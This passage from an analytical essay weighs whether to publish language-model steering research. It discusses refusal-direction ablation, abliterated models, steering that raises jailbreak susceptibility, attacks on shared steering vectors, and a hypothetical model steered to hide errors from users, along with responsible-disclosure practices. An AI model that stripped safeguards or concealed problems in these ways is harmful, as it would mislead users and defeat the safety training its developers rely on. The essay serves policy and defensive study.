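| Closed, but 100 operators can use the method on an open-weight model | 110 | 1,100 | 600 | Do not publish in full |

The third case could arise if most of the operators could hide problems just as well by telling the model not to mention them. This is quite plausible, because Bohacek and colleagues found that a written instruction reduced flattery as much as their steering did. The team could test this in an afternoon.

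Reviewers can easily overlook the fourth case, in which outsiders reuse the method but not the vector. Reviewers who assess only the model in the paper would miss most of the risk.

### How far to trust the numbers

A real team would not know any of these inputs precisely. If A, p and H could each be four times too high or too low, the marginal risk for the open-weight model could be anywhere from 31 to 128,000 hidden problems a year.

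The three estimates will seldom all be too high or all be too low. If their errors are independent, and each input has a nine-in-ten chance of lying within a factor of four of the team's estimate, the marginal risk has the same chance of lying between about 180 and 22,000. (This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common choice for quantities that multiply.) The marginal risk has roughly a one-in-five chance of being below 600, in which case publishing would have been right.

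Multiplying three best guesses together makes a publication look safer than it is. The central estimate of 2,000 can be too high by at most 2,000, because harm cannot fall below zero, but it can be too low by tens of thousands. Under the same assumptions, the average marginal risk is about 5,800, nearly three times the central estimate. For the closed model the average is about 290, still well below the benefit of 600. For the open-weight model with an easier route it is about 580, almost equal to the benefit.

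Better data would narrow the ranges, but they are hard to get. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much harm would occur without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert reviewers, and then how much the models add. Steering has little comparable history. An operator who makes a model conceal problems won't report doing so, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use their copies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

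The inequality is therefore more useful for deciding which input to investigate than for reaching a verdict. In the invented case, the team would learn more from a quick test of written instructions than from a long argument about whether p is 1 or 3 per cent. The inequality is least useful when a small chance of an enormous harm dominates H, as with help in making a biological weapon, because the answer then depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can estimate well.

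### Compared with what?

A is the number of people who could not have carried out the misuse without the publication, so it depends on what we assume they already have. Much of the recent work on marginal risk concerns this baseline. Nearly all of that work assesses model releases rather than papers about models, but the same difficulty arises for both.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out an influential early method for assessing added risk in six steps. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies the paper examined were incomplete by this standard. The method does not include a way to weigh the added risk against the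 benefits of release.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues played the part of an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They then compared it with models that people could already use. On a set of outside biology tests, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, and about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3. The researchers gave this comparison extra weight because little can be done about an open-weight model after its release.

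Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. They did not train the rival open-weight models in the same way, which makes the gap between those models and gpt-oss look larger than it was. A team with a steering result could run a smaller version of the experiment. It would give some volunteers only the existing literature and others the new paper as well, then count how many in each group can produce the effect.

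The risk a publication adds depends on which existing technology it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they mean. With the second baseline, every release raises the starting point for the next, so each can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the same criticism of most AI companies' safety rules. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects a baseline that includes every available model, because some models without adequate safeguards are already widespread and capable of significant harm.

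This can go wrong if, in the invented case, two teams independently find the honesty direction in the same open-weight model. Each expects the other to publish, so each sets its own A at zero, and both publish. Together they add 2,000 hidden problems a year that neither counted. Asking Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field prevents this, because the direction would have stayed private if both teams had followed a rule of holding back.

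GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds a similar weakness in company policies that let a developer relax its precautions once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker precautions. The developer may misjudge the competitor's model. Even if it doesn't, some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model still does damage.

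One safeguard is to limit total risk as well as the risk each publication adds. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of risk before they measure marginal risk, or many small increases will exceed that level without anyone noticing. No single author can know the total risk for a whole field, but a conference or funder can track it better because it sees many papers on the same behaviour.

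### Why a verdict expires

Each input describes conditions at a particular time, and some of those conditions change quickly. In 2024 *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* rated the added risk from open models that find software flaws as low. It reported no known evidence that attackers had used them successfully, and it stated the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

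By August 2026 that assumption needed to be reassessed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it trailed them in building attacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The same abilities help defenders, as the Firefox repairs show, so the old verdict may still hold, but nobody should rely on it without redoing the assessment.

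For steering, harm (H) is the term most likely to grow. A chatbot that hides a mistake misleads one reader, who may notice, but a model that runs a company's accounts for days without supervision can base hundreds of later decisions on the same mistake. If H in the invented closed case rises from 500 hidden problems to 4,000, the marginal risk becomes 10 × 0.02 × 4,000 = 800. This exceeds the benefit of 600, even though the direction, the paper and the number of people with access have not changed.

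A can also grow as AI systems become able to run interpretability experiments for people who lack the skill. Any verdict that depends on a model being closed may not last long either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Even if outsiders can't use a method on any comparably capable model when the paper appears, they may be able to use it on a downloadable one by the time of the conference.

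Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging the line of research a paper contributes to, along with the models and methods likely to follow. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said that propagandists could not use it because its output was so hard to direct. Later models were already becoming easier to direct by the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

A decision not to publish can also go out of date, because the risk of publishing falls if operators stop using an old model or developers find a repair that works. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any material change in a model's training, design, tools or form of release, and authors could set similar conditions for reviewing a decision about a paper. These conditions are most useful for work that is still private, because publication is so hard to undo.

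## What authors have published and how they justified it

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest public record of a decision to publish this kind of research. The paper reported that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended on a single internal direction. The researchers released the method and code and explained why they thought this was acceptable. A supervisor of the project later publicly reconsidered the decision and concluded that part of the reasoning was mistaken.

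### A method released before its paper

Five of the seven authors first described the result on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the Alignment Forum. They linked to a working demonstration and included a few of the altered models' answers to harmful requests. A preprint followed in June. Later that year, Arditi and colleagues published the finished paper in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

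The method had been public for months by the time the conference reviewed the paper, so its reviewers could influence how the paper described its risks but not who had access to the technique. The forum post credits two researchers for their review, both of whom became co-authors on the paper, and does not mention a separate ethics review.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* includes an ethics section on whether publishing a new way to remove a model's safeguards was good on balance. The researchers argued that they were introducing no new risk. Others had already shown that a little retraining on harmful examples undoes a chat model's safety training, and the developers of every model in the study had also released a version that never had safety training. The researchers conceded that their method was simpler and cheaper than retraining, but noted that it was not the first.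 They hoped that evidence of fragile safeguards would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage others to develop sturdier safety training.

In the conference version, Arditi and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim. They acknowledge that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open-weight models, but still hold that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing such models. The change matters because a publication that adds even a little risk, unlike one that adds none, needs some benefit to justify it.

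The case for low risk is also hard to reconcile with the case for high benefit. One more demonstration that safety training is fragile would teach defenders little if everyone who mattered already knew it. It would teach them more if many developers and officials did not know, but then many people who wanted a model without safeguards probably didn't know either.

### What the critics disputed

The longest exchanges under the forum post were about the value and originality of the finding, and misuse came up mostly in passing. One critic objected to treating refusal as a safety problem, since a model that does what its user asks is hardly out of control. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, replied that the team mainly wanted to test interpretability on a practical task. He added that refusals would be important once models could help terrorists make biological weapons, which he did not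 think they could do in 2024. Another reader thought nobody should train a model that dangerous, and anyone who did by accident should destroy it instead of relying on safeguards.

A second dispute was over whether the method was useful. A sceptic doubted that someone who only wanted to remove refusals, with no attachment to interpretability, would choose it over retraining. Nanda answered that a cheaper way to remove safeguards was a real result, even if it was the opposite of helpful, and that it might suit people with very little computing power.

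It was awkward for the authors to argue that the finding was both impressive and harmless, because they had to say that it improved on existing methods but made no practical difference. If the sceptic's doubts were correct, they would have been the best defence of the decision to publish.

Members of another research team complained that they had shown essentially the same thing months earlier in a public notebook. The authors replied that they had not known about the notebook, which covered one prompt on one model, and they added a section on related work to the post. The dispute was about academic credit, but it also bears on risk, because the post could reveal less that was new if the notebook had already made much of it public.

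### Ethics statements in later papers

Five steering papers from 2026 show how varied later practice has been, though they are too few to represent the field.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, withheld the most. They studied steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as explaining how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering mostly worked, and the models generally still refused plainly harmful requests. But all four models tested became easier to trick with prompts designed to bypass safeguards. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering lowered the safety score under such prompts from 0.55 out of 1 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the method.

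Goyal and Daumé shared their code but not the specific steering settings that could weaken deployed models. Withholding the settings gives much less protection once the code is public. They reported only aggregate scores, without example answers. The scores are enough to warn a developer who is considering this kind of steering.

Two other papers do not mention withholding anything and justify publication with arguments about access. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal steering takes effect inside three small models. They admit that their analysis may help people remove safeguards more effectively. They think the benefits outweigh this risk, because a better understanding may lead to better defences and because attackers can already get round safeguards with ordinary prompts, whereas steering requires white-box access.

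Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, set out the access argument in more detail. Their method separates a steering vector into simpler components, and in some tests it made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They write that they do not wish to understate this risk. An attacker would need white-box access, a set of examples labelled for safety and the ability to intervene while the model runs, and they argue that anyone with all three could retrain the model instead. They also suggest that defenders could use the components to strengthen refusals, but did not test this.

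Another justification is timing. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the steering vectors people share online. It supplies a defence and a screening test, which together stopped the attack in every combination the researchers tried. They argue that few people share vectors so far, so publishing now gives the maintainers of the sharing sites and tools time to add checks. This justification is stronger than most because a remedy exists and a few maintainers can apply it for everyone. It would be stronger still if the researchers had warned those maintainers privately first, but their disclosure statement does not mention doing so.

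*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a thesis, looks for text that imitates the effect of a steering vector when added to a prompt. According to its ethics statement, the result has little offensive value because text made for one model is of little use against another. The experiments used small public models, and the thesis contains no harmful outputs.

| Work | Risk admitted | Main reason for publishing | Withheld |
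|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Removing safeguards becomes marginally easier | The weakness was known, and evidence of it can inform release decisions | Nothing stated |
| Goyal and Daumé | Others could misuse vectors that weaken safeguards | Developers need to know about a hidden cost of steering | Steering settings and example answers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Removing safeguards may become more effective | Easier attacks exist, and understanding may lead to defences | Nothing stated |
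| *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* | Others could use the procedure against deployed models | A defence exists, and few people share vectors yet | Nothing stated |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | Models may comply more with harmful requests | The result shows that the method works, and attackers have more direct routes | Nothing stated |
| *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* | The work can sometimes help people get round safeguards | The aim is defensive and the offensive value small | Harmful outputs |

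All six works state the danger plainly, but none of their ethics statements estimates how many people could cause harm who could not before, the number that matters most in the marginal-risk inequality.

### How demanding is white-box access?

Cheng and Hiramatsu and their colleagues tested only open-weight models, so the need for white-box access keeps out few determined people. The supervisor of the 2024 study had argued for publishing on the ground that one determined person can supply altered copies to the whole world, so someone would have done it anyway. This also weakens the claim that steering is too demanding to worry about, since only the person supplying the copies has to meet the demands.

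The thesis on imitating vectors raises a further doubt, because if text can reproduce the effect of a steering vector, a discovery that required white-box access might one day be usable without it. The evidence for this is still weak, since the approach had a high success rate with a vector for German but very mixed results for refusal.

### When an easier attack makes a paper harmless

Authors who say that easier attacks exist are making a stronger claim than authors who say only that attacks exist. The difference is easiest to see from the position of one person who wants one particular result. Let c be the cost to that person, in time and money, of the cheapest method already available, and let n be the cost of the method in the new paper. The paper then saves them

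saving = max(0, c − n)

Cheng and colleagues claim that their new method costs more than the old one, so their paper offers no saving. Arditi and colleagues made only a weaker claim in 2024, because they said their method was simpler and cheaper than retraining.

The stronger claim can still fail, first because the easier attack may not produce the same result. A prompt that gets round a safeguard once is not equivalent to an altered copy of the model that never refuses anyone, so an author who compares the effort each takes is comparing attacks with different results.

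The attack also has to be easier for the people who might misuse the paper. Retraining a model, which is routine in a laboratory, can be daunting on a home computer. Researchers are poorly placed to judge how hard an attack is for other people, because almost everything in their own field looks easy to them.

The easier attack may also stop working. If the developer of a closed model blocks the prompts that work today, c rises, and a method that was once second best may become the easiest one left.

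Even if there is an easier way to remove refusals, there may not be one for other safety behaviours, so an author who studies another behaviour cannot justify publication with the argument used in papers on refusal.

### What happened after the 2024 study

In a later review, which appears under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the supervisor recalls thinking that publication was "clearly fine" because anyone who really cared could already retrain a model cheaply. The supervisor then writes, "I was wrong on that one". About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, were named after an adapted version of the technique, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each.

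The supervisor's explanation is that the technique was easier and cheaper than retraining, and that other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. This mattered most to enthusiasts with few resources, much as Nanda had suggested to the sceptic in the comments. These enthusiasts were in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to apply the method but not to invent it. The authors' code was only part of what reached them, so a team estimating the effect of releasing its code should allow for what others will build on it.

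These figures measure demand rather than harm. Some of the people who downloaded an altered model probably wanted one that would readily answer harmless questions, which is the problem Goyal and Daumé were trying to solve. Others would have found a retrained model instead. The supervisor still believes that models without safeguards would have been available without the paper, and guesses that its effect on misuse was small.

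The effect on research was much larger. The supervisor counts more than 400 citations and says that the work inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, and that for a time people often named it as what had drawn them to interpretability. This was also unexpected. The project began as an attempt to trace the full mechanism of refusal, the published result was a fallback, and the supervisor had not thought it especially important.

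The supervisor therefore underestimated both the demand for the technique and its value to science. The overall verdict, that the benefit to research outweighs the rest, is plausible, but it comes from someone with a stake in the paper, and the review includes no measurement of misuse. The review is good evidence that well-informed authors can misjudge who will use their work, but much weaker evidence about whether they should have published.

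### If every paper relies on the same argument

The weaker claim, that attacks already exist, becomes more dangerous as more authors use it. Suppose that removing a certain safeguard takes a skilled person 100 hours, and that ten papers each shorten the job by 30 per cent. Every author can truthfully write that attacks were already possible. After the tenth paper, the job takes a little under three hours (100 × 0.7¹⁰). That paper saved only about 70 minutes, but together the ten have brought the job within reach of people who would never have spent 100 hours on it.

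The stronger claim does not have this flaw, because any number of papers could describe attacks harder than an existing one without making the easiest attack any easier. But the two claims sound alike in an ethics statement, so a reviewer may accept one as if it were the other.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) lists the 2024 method beside retraining as a standard way for an attacker to strip a model's refusals. Authors can now cite the 2024 study as proof that attacks exist, just as that study cited earlier work on retraining. One way to stop the baseline from drifting would be to compare each new paper with what was possible on a fixed date, such as two years before, so that a series of small reductions in the effort an attack takes remains visible.

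The harm that each misuser can do may also grow after publication. Arditi and colleagues tested chat models, which only write text. Two weeks after their forum post, another post reported applying the technique to an agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software. By November 2026, *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) was comparing pairs of cybersecurity agents to test the effect of removing refusals. An agent without safeguards may carry out a harmful request instead of explaining how someone else could. The comparison with retraining doesn't capture this, because both methods now lead to a more dangerous result, and a cost saving that mattered little for a chatbot may matter a good deal for an agent.

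### The defences that followed

Arditi and colleagues hoped their result would lead to more robust safety training, and to some extent it did. The supervisor's review highlights a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique. One later defence, refusal feature adversarial training, suppresses the refusal signal during training so that the model learns to refuse without depending on it. Another defence spreads refusal across a model's internal computation, which makes it harder to isolate. Researchers have also tried to make safety training more resistant to small amounts of retraining, but that weakness was known before 2024, so the refusal study can't be the only reason for this work.

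Each of these defences tries to protect the refusal. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* instead tests deleting the dangerous knowledge, so that a model would have little to reveal even without refusals. The researchers wanted a method that developers could use after tests had revealed a dangerous ability. It had to withstand both retraining and the 2024 technique while leaving the model's other skills intact. They experimented on harmless substitutes, recalling facts and running code, which let them publish their results without teaching anyone about weapons. None of the methods they tried met all the requirements.

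They also point out that no change to a model's parameters can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch. A defence can only make recovery harder, which raises c in the formula above, and it helps little unless it does so for every route. If it blocks the 2024 technique but not retraining, attackers will go back to retraining. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) examines another candidate defence. The adapted attack appeared shortly after the forum post, but more than two years later researchers were still looking for a defence that works against both routes.

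## Withholding part of a result

Authors who think a full paper would add too much risk can often publish most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe list forms of disclosure ranging from basic insights, through detailed results, code and data, to trained models and easy-to-use tools. The table below lists the parts authors could withhold from a typical steering result on an open-weight model, starting with the least revealing. Each row assumes the authors also withhold everything in the rows above it. The rebuilding times are rough guesses.

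| Withheld detail | What science loses | How easily a skilled reader could rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Example outputs | Readers can't check whether the scores are fair | In minutes, by running the model |
| Prompts | Readers can't tell whether the vector captures the behaviour or an accident of wording | In hours, by writing similar ones |
| Steering vector, layer and strength | Nobody can repeat the exact experiment | In about a day, with the authors' code |
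| Code | Nobody can find its bugs, or the small choices that the paper leaves out | In days, from a good description |
| The model's name | Nobody can test the claim on that model, and its users get no warning | In days, by trying popular models in turn |
| The method | Readers have to take the result on trust | In weeks, or never, depending on how new the idea is |
| The existence of the result | Everything, including the warning | Only by discovering it independently |

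Withholding a detail gives protection only if readers cannot work it out from what remains. Publishing the example texts, the layer and the model's name in effect publishes the steering vector. Withholding code also protects less than it seems to, because working code for standard methods is already public. For example, Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey. Readers can also narrow an unnamed model to a short list from details such as 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

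Example outputs are the easiest part of a result to withhold, but readers need them to check the scores. A model steered too strongly produces nonsense, and an automatic judge looking for refusals may count the nonsense as compliance. Readers who see only the scores can't rule this out. Authors could allow a partial check by releasing the outputs for harmless requests.

### When the claim itself is the hazard

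The last row of the table is the hardest to judge because just knowing that a result exists can be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Suppose a skilled person thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a certain behaviour depends on a single direction, and that a thorough search would take ten days. Such searches would take an average of 100 days per success (ten days divided by 0.1). A credible announcement that the direction exists raises the chance to nearly 1 and cuts the average to about ten days, even though it contains no technical detail. If the announcement also includes a score, the searcher knows when to stop.

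Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, describes finding a way to cut the computing resources a quantum computer would need to attack elliptic-curve cryptography by a factor of ten. This cryptography protects cryptocurrencies, among other things. Computers able to run the attack do not exist yet, but they might within years, and he met objections to publishing. In March 2026 he and his colleagues published their estimates of the resources needed but withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for carrying out the attack. They included a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that let outsiders verify the estimates without learning how to carry out the attack, as Google Research explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

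About two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources and were slightly better on one measure. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. The team's earlier papers contained the key technique, and Schrottenloher had read them. Gidney adds that conspicuous secrecy attracts people to a problem, that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough for someone to find it, and that criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten. He now thinks the team should publish openly.

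One case in which the people withholding a result had already partly disclosed it is weak evidence about withholding in general. But most steering results are similar, because the method is public and only the behaviour or the model is new. A specialist who learns that a single direction controls a particular behaviour in a particular model knows nearly everything needed to reproduce the result. A vaguer warning, that some open-weight models can be made to hide their errors, reveals less and still gives operators a reason to check. A two-month delay is worthwhile if the developer can repair the model in that time.

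### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Software researchers use coordinated disclosure to give developers time to fix a flaw before its details are published. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for example, covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. Its new deadlines apply to reports sent from January 2027.

1. The finder sends a private report to whoever maintains the software. At Anthropic a person generally confirms the flaw first, and the company includes a proposed fix where it can.
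2. The maintainer acknowledges the report. After 15 days of silence, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.
3. The maintainer repairs the flaw. Anthropic allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with 14 more on request if the work is progressing. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Reports sent before 2027 have a 90-day deadline.
4. The finder publishes when the deadline passes or the repair appears, whichever comes first. After a repair, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before giving full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

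The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act, but it also means that an unrepaired flaw may become public. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and, as far as the company knew, repaired 629 flaws, or 12 per cent of those reported. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share should rise, but repair is slow even in software, where it usually works.

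A team that finds a dangerous direction in a closed model could follow the same four steps. The developer could reproduce the finding on its own machines, then retrain the model or add a monitor. The repair period may end without a fix, though. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress against them. A team reporting a steering result should therefore agree with the developer at the start on what to publish if there is no fix by the deadline.

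### Where the procedure fails for open-weight models

With an open-weight model, nobody can complete the third step for copies already downloaded. It is also unclear who should receive the report. The original developer is an obvious choice, but websites also host the model, and many companies may run adapted versions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests centres that would pass each report to everyone subscribed to the relevant label. Meta, for instance, would subscribe to "Llama 3.3". This would get the warning to more people who can act on it. But a warning sent to thousands of operators is hardly private, and in the invented bookkeeping case the operators were the likely attackers.

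The deadline also loses much of its purpose. When a software flaw becomes public before it is fixed, users can at least switch the program off. The bookkeeping clients have no control over the model, so they can do little with the published information.

A private report to the developer still has some value. The developer can change how it trains the next version and check whether its closed models have the same weakness. Hosting sites can prepare to screen for altered copies. Authors could tie the waiting period to one of these events, such as the release of the next version, instead of a fixed number of days for a repair, because no repair will reach the old copies.

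### Where researchers can report a flaw

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36 per cent of them, though only 8 per cent of the companies that develop models lacked one. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific problems. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and only three of those accepted reports about them. Some of the others said that such problems have little effect on security or don't recur reliably. OpenAI's reason was that they "cannot be fixed directly". The kinds of flaw that Piao and colleagues name in these policies don't include changes to a model's activations.

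The reporting channels at two leading developers are poorly suited to interpretability findings. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) to acknowledge reports about its websites and other systems within three business days. It excludes adversarial testing of its models from the policy and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, with no stated response time. The company supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

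OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme in March that pays for reports of safety problems, such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are outside its scope. OpenAI may also consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A steering result without a known fix would probably not meet that condition. Neither company's document mentions interpretability or steering.

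OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private programmes instead. In July OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of its biological safety tests. Accepted testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) covered all prompts, findings and communications. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI Frontiers criticises overly broad agreements of this kind, and developers who grade reports by criteria that outsiders cannot see. Secrecy is understandable for dangerous biology, but an agreement with no end date removes both the fourth step of coordinated disclosure and the developer's deadline.

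A researcher who finds a flaw shared by several models has even more work to do. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, which recipients said they need to know to set priorities. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

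Longpre and colleagues' remedy is a single form, developed with help from Hugging Face, that has six required questions and can be sent to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The system keeps no copy by default, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to faster repairs. If a researcher uses it to report a withheld steering method, each additional recipient could leak the method.

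### GPT-2 and release in stages

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 because it said it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how convincing the models' text was and to work on detecting it. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

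That was some reassurance, but only about the smaller versions, and people who spread fake news rarely say how they wrote it. The delay also failed to keep the capability scarce, because the two students at Brown University who rebuilt the model published their full-sized version in August. The University of Washington built another model, Grover, to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The university published the code but, for several months, gave the largest model's weights only to researchers who asked by email.

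Releasing a result in stages lets authors stop if an early release causes harm, as long as someone is monitoring for harm and nobody else supplies the next stage. The students needed a lot of computing power to rebuild GPT-2, but computing a steering vector takes minutes, so for a steering result authors would do better to release the knowledge in stages, starting with a general warning and overall scores, then the method, then the code. Navaie would let them delay the later stages until the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

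### Access for vetted researchers

Authors can also share the withheld details with a few people rather than delay them for everyone. Biologists discussed a similar arrangement for two bird flu papers in 2011–2012. Navaie counts sharing with vetted replicators as a legitimate form of disclosure, so a study can meet his standard of openness without a public release.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a set of tests for dangerous biomedical answers, sets unusually specific terms for access. Applicants state their research purpose, their institution and how they will store the material. They agree not to pass it on, use it to make models more capable or reproduce sensitive content in public. They may receive only as much of it as their purpose requires. These terms would suit withheld steering prompts and outputs with little change.

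They would suit a steering vector less well, because it is so easy to copy. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up about 8 kilobytes, less than most photographs. If each of k recipients has an independent chance q of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the withheld material, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and 45 per cent with thirty. Authors who want wide scrutiny could run other researchers' tests on their own machine and return only the scores, but the researchers would then have to trust them to run the tests honestly. Requiring an institutional affiliation may reduce the chance that each recipient leaks the material, but it would exclude capable people who don't have one.

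### Checking what readers cannot see

Most readers will never get access to the withheld material, so they need another reason to believe the result. One option is for a trusted third party to repeat the experiment. The authors give it the model, examples, code and vector. It runs everything on its own machines, tries some new examples, and publishes what it ran and what it found. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a confidential panel or approved independent auditors do this for sensitive papers. The panel would also check whether the material is dangerous enough to withhold. A funder could give its reviewers the same details in a confidential annex to a grant proposal.

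In Anthropic's software programme, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws by November 2026 and confirmed 6,009. The other 367, about 6 per cent, were false alarms that would otherwise have been reported to maintainers as real. Anthropic pays the firms, so a sceptic may want a more independent judge, but the firms reproduce each flaw themselves. Outside checking is easier for software than for interpretability, because a reviewer can see whether a program crashes, but one who reproduces a steering effect may still disagree with the paper's explanation of it.

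A cryptographic commitment solves a different problem. It lets authors fix a withheld detail now and show later that they have not changed it:

c = H(detail, random value)

H is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

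1. The team puts the vector, layer, strength, code and test scores into one file. This is the detail.
2. A computer generates a long random value.
3. The team computes c from the two together and prints it in the public paper.
4. The team stores the file and the random value safely. If it loses either, it can never open the commitment.
5. When the danger has passed, the team publishes both. Anyone can compute H again, and if the answer is c, the file is the original one.

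The random value prevents guessing. If the team hashed only the model's name and the layer, 30 likely models of 40 layers each would give 1,200 possible answers. A laptop could hash them all in less than a second and find the one that gives c. A 256-bit random value multiplies the possibilities by 2²⁵⁶, which is far too many to try.

Anthropic uses commitments on a large scale. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described powerful attacks on software whose makers had not yet fixed it. They published hashes of 15 withheld documents and promised to reveal each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. By November the company's public ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hashed document, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, because an extra space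 would change the hash. The list does not include a random value. This probably matters little for long technical reports that nobody could guess word for word, but it would matter for a short detail that could be guessed, such as a layer number.

A matching hash proves that the text existed when c became public and that nobody has altered it since. That date is only as reliable as the evidence for when outsiders could first see c. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. An archived copy of the page, or the conference's copy of the paper, would be better evidence.

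The hash does not prove that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues say that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A careless team can commit to a worthless vector. A dishonest team could commit to several contradictory results and later open only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic guards against this by never deleting a hash from its ledger and by marking those it withdraws, so readers can see how many remain unopened. A hash cannot force anyone to open a commitment, so the paper should give a date or condition for doing so.

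Commitments work best with outside replication. The third party can compute c from the file it tested and include c in its public statement. Readers then know that someone has tested the result, and when the team releases its file, readers can confirm that it is the file that was tested. The hash also protects the team's claim to have been first, which removes one reason to publish in a hurry.

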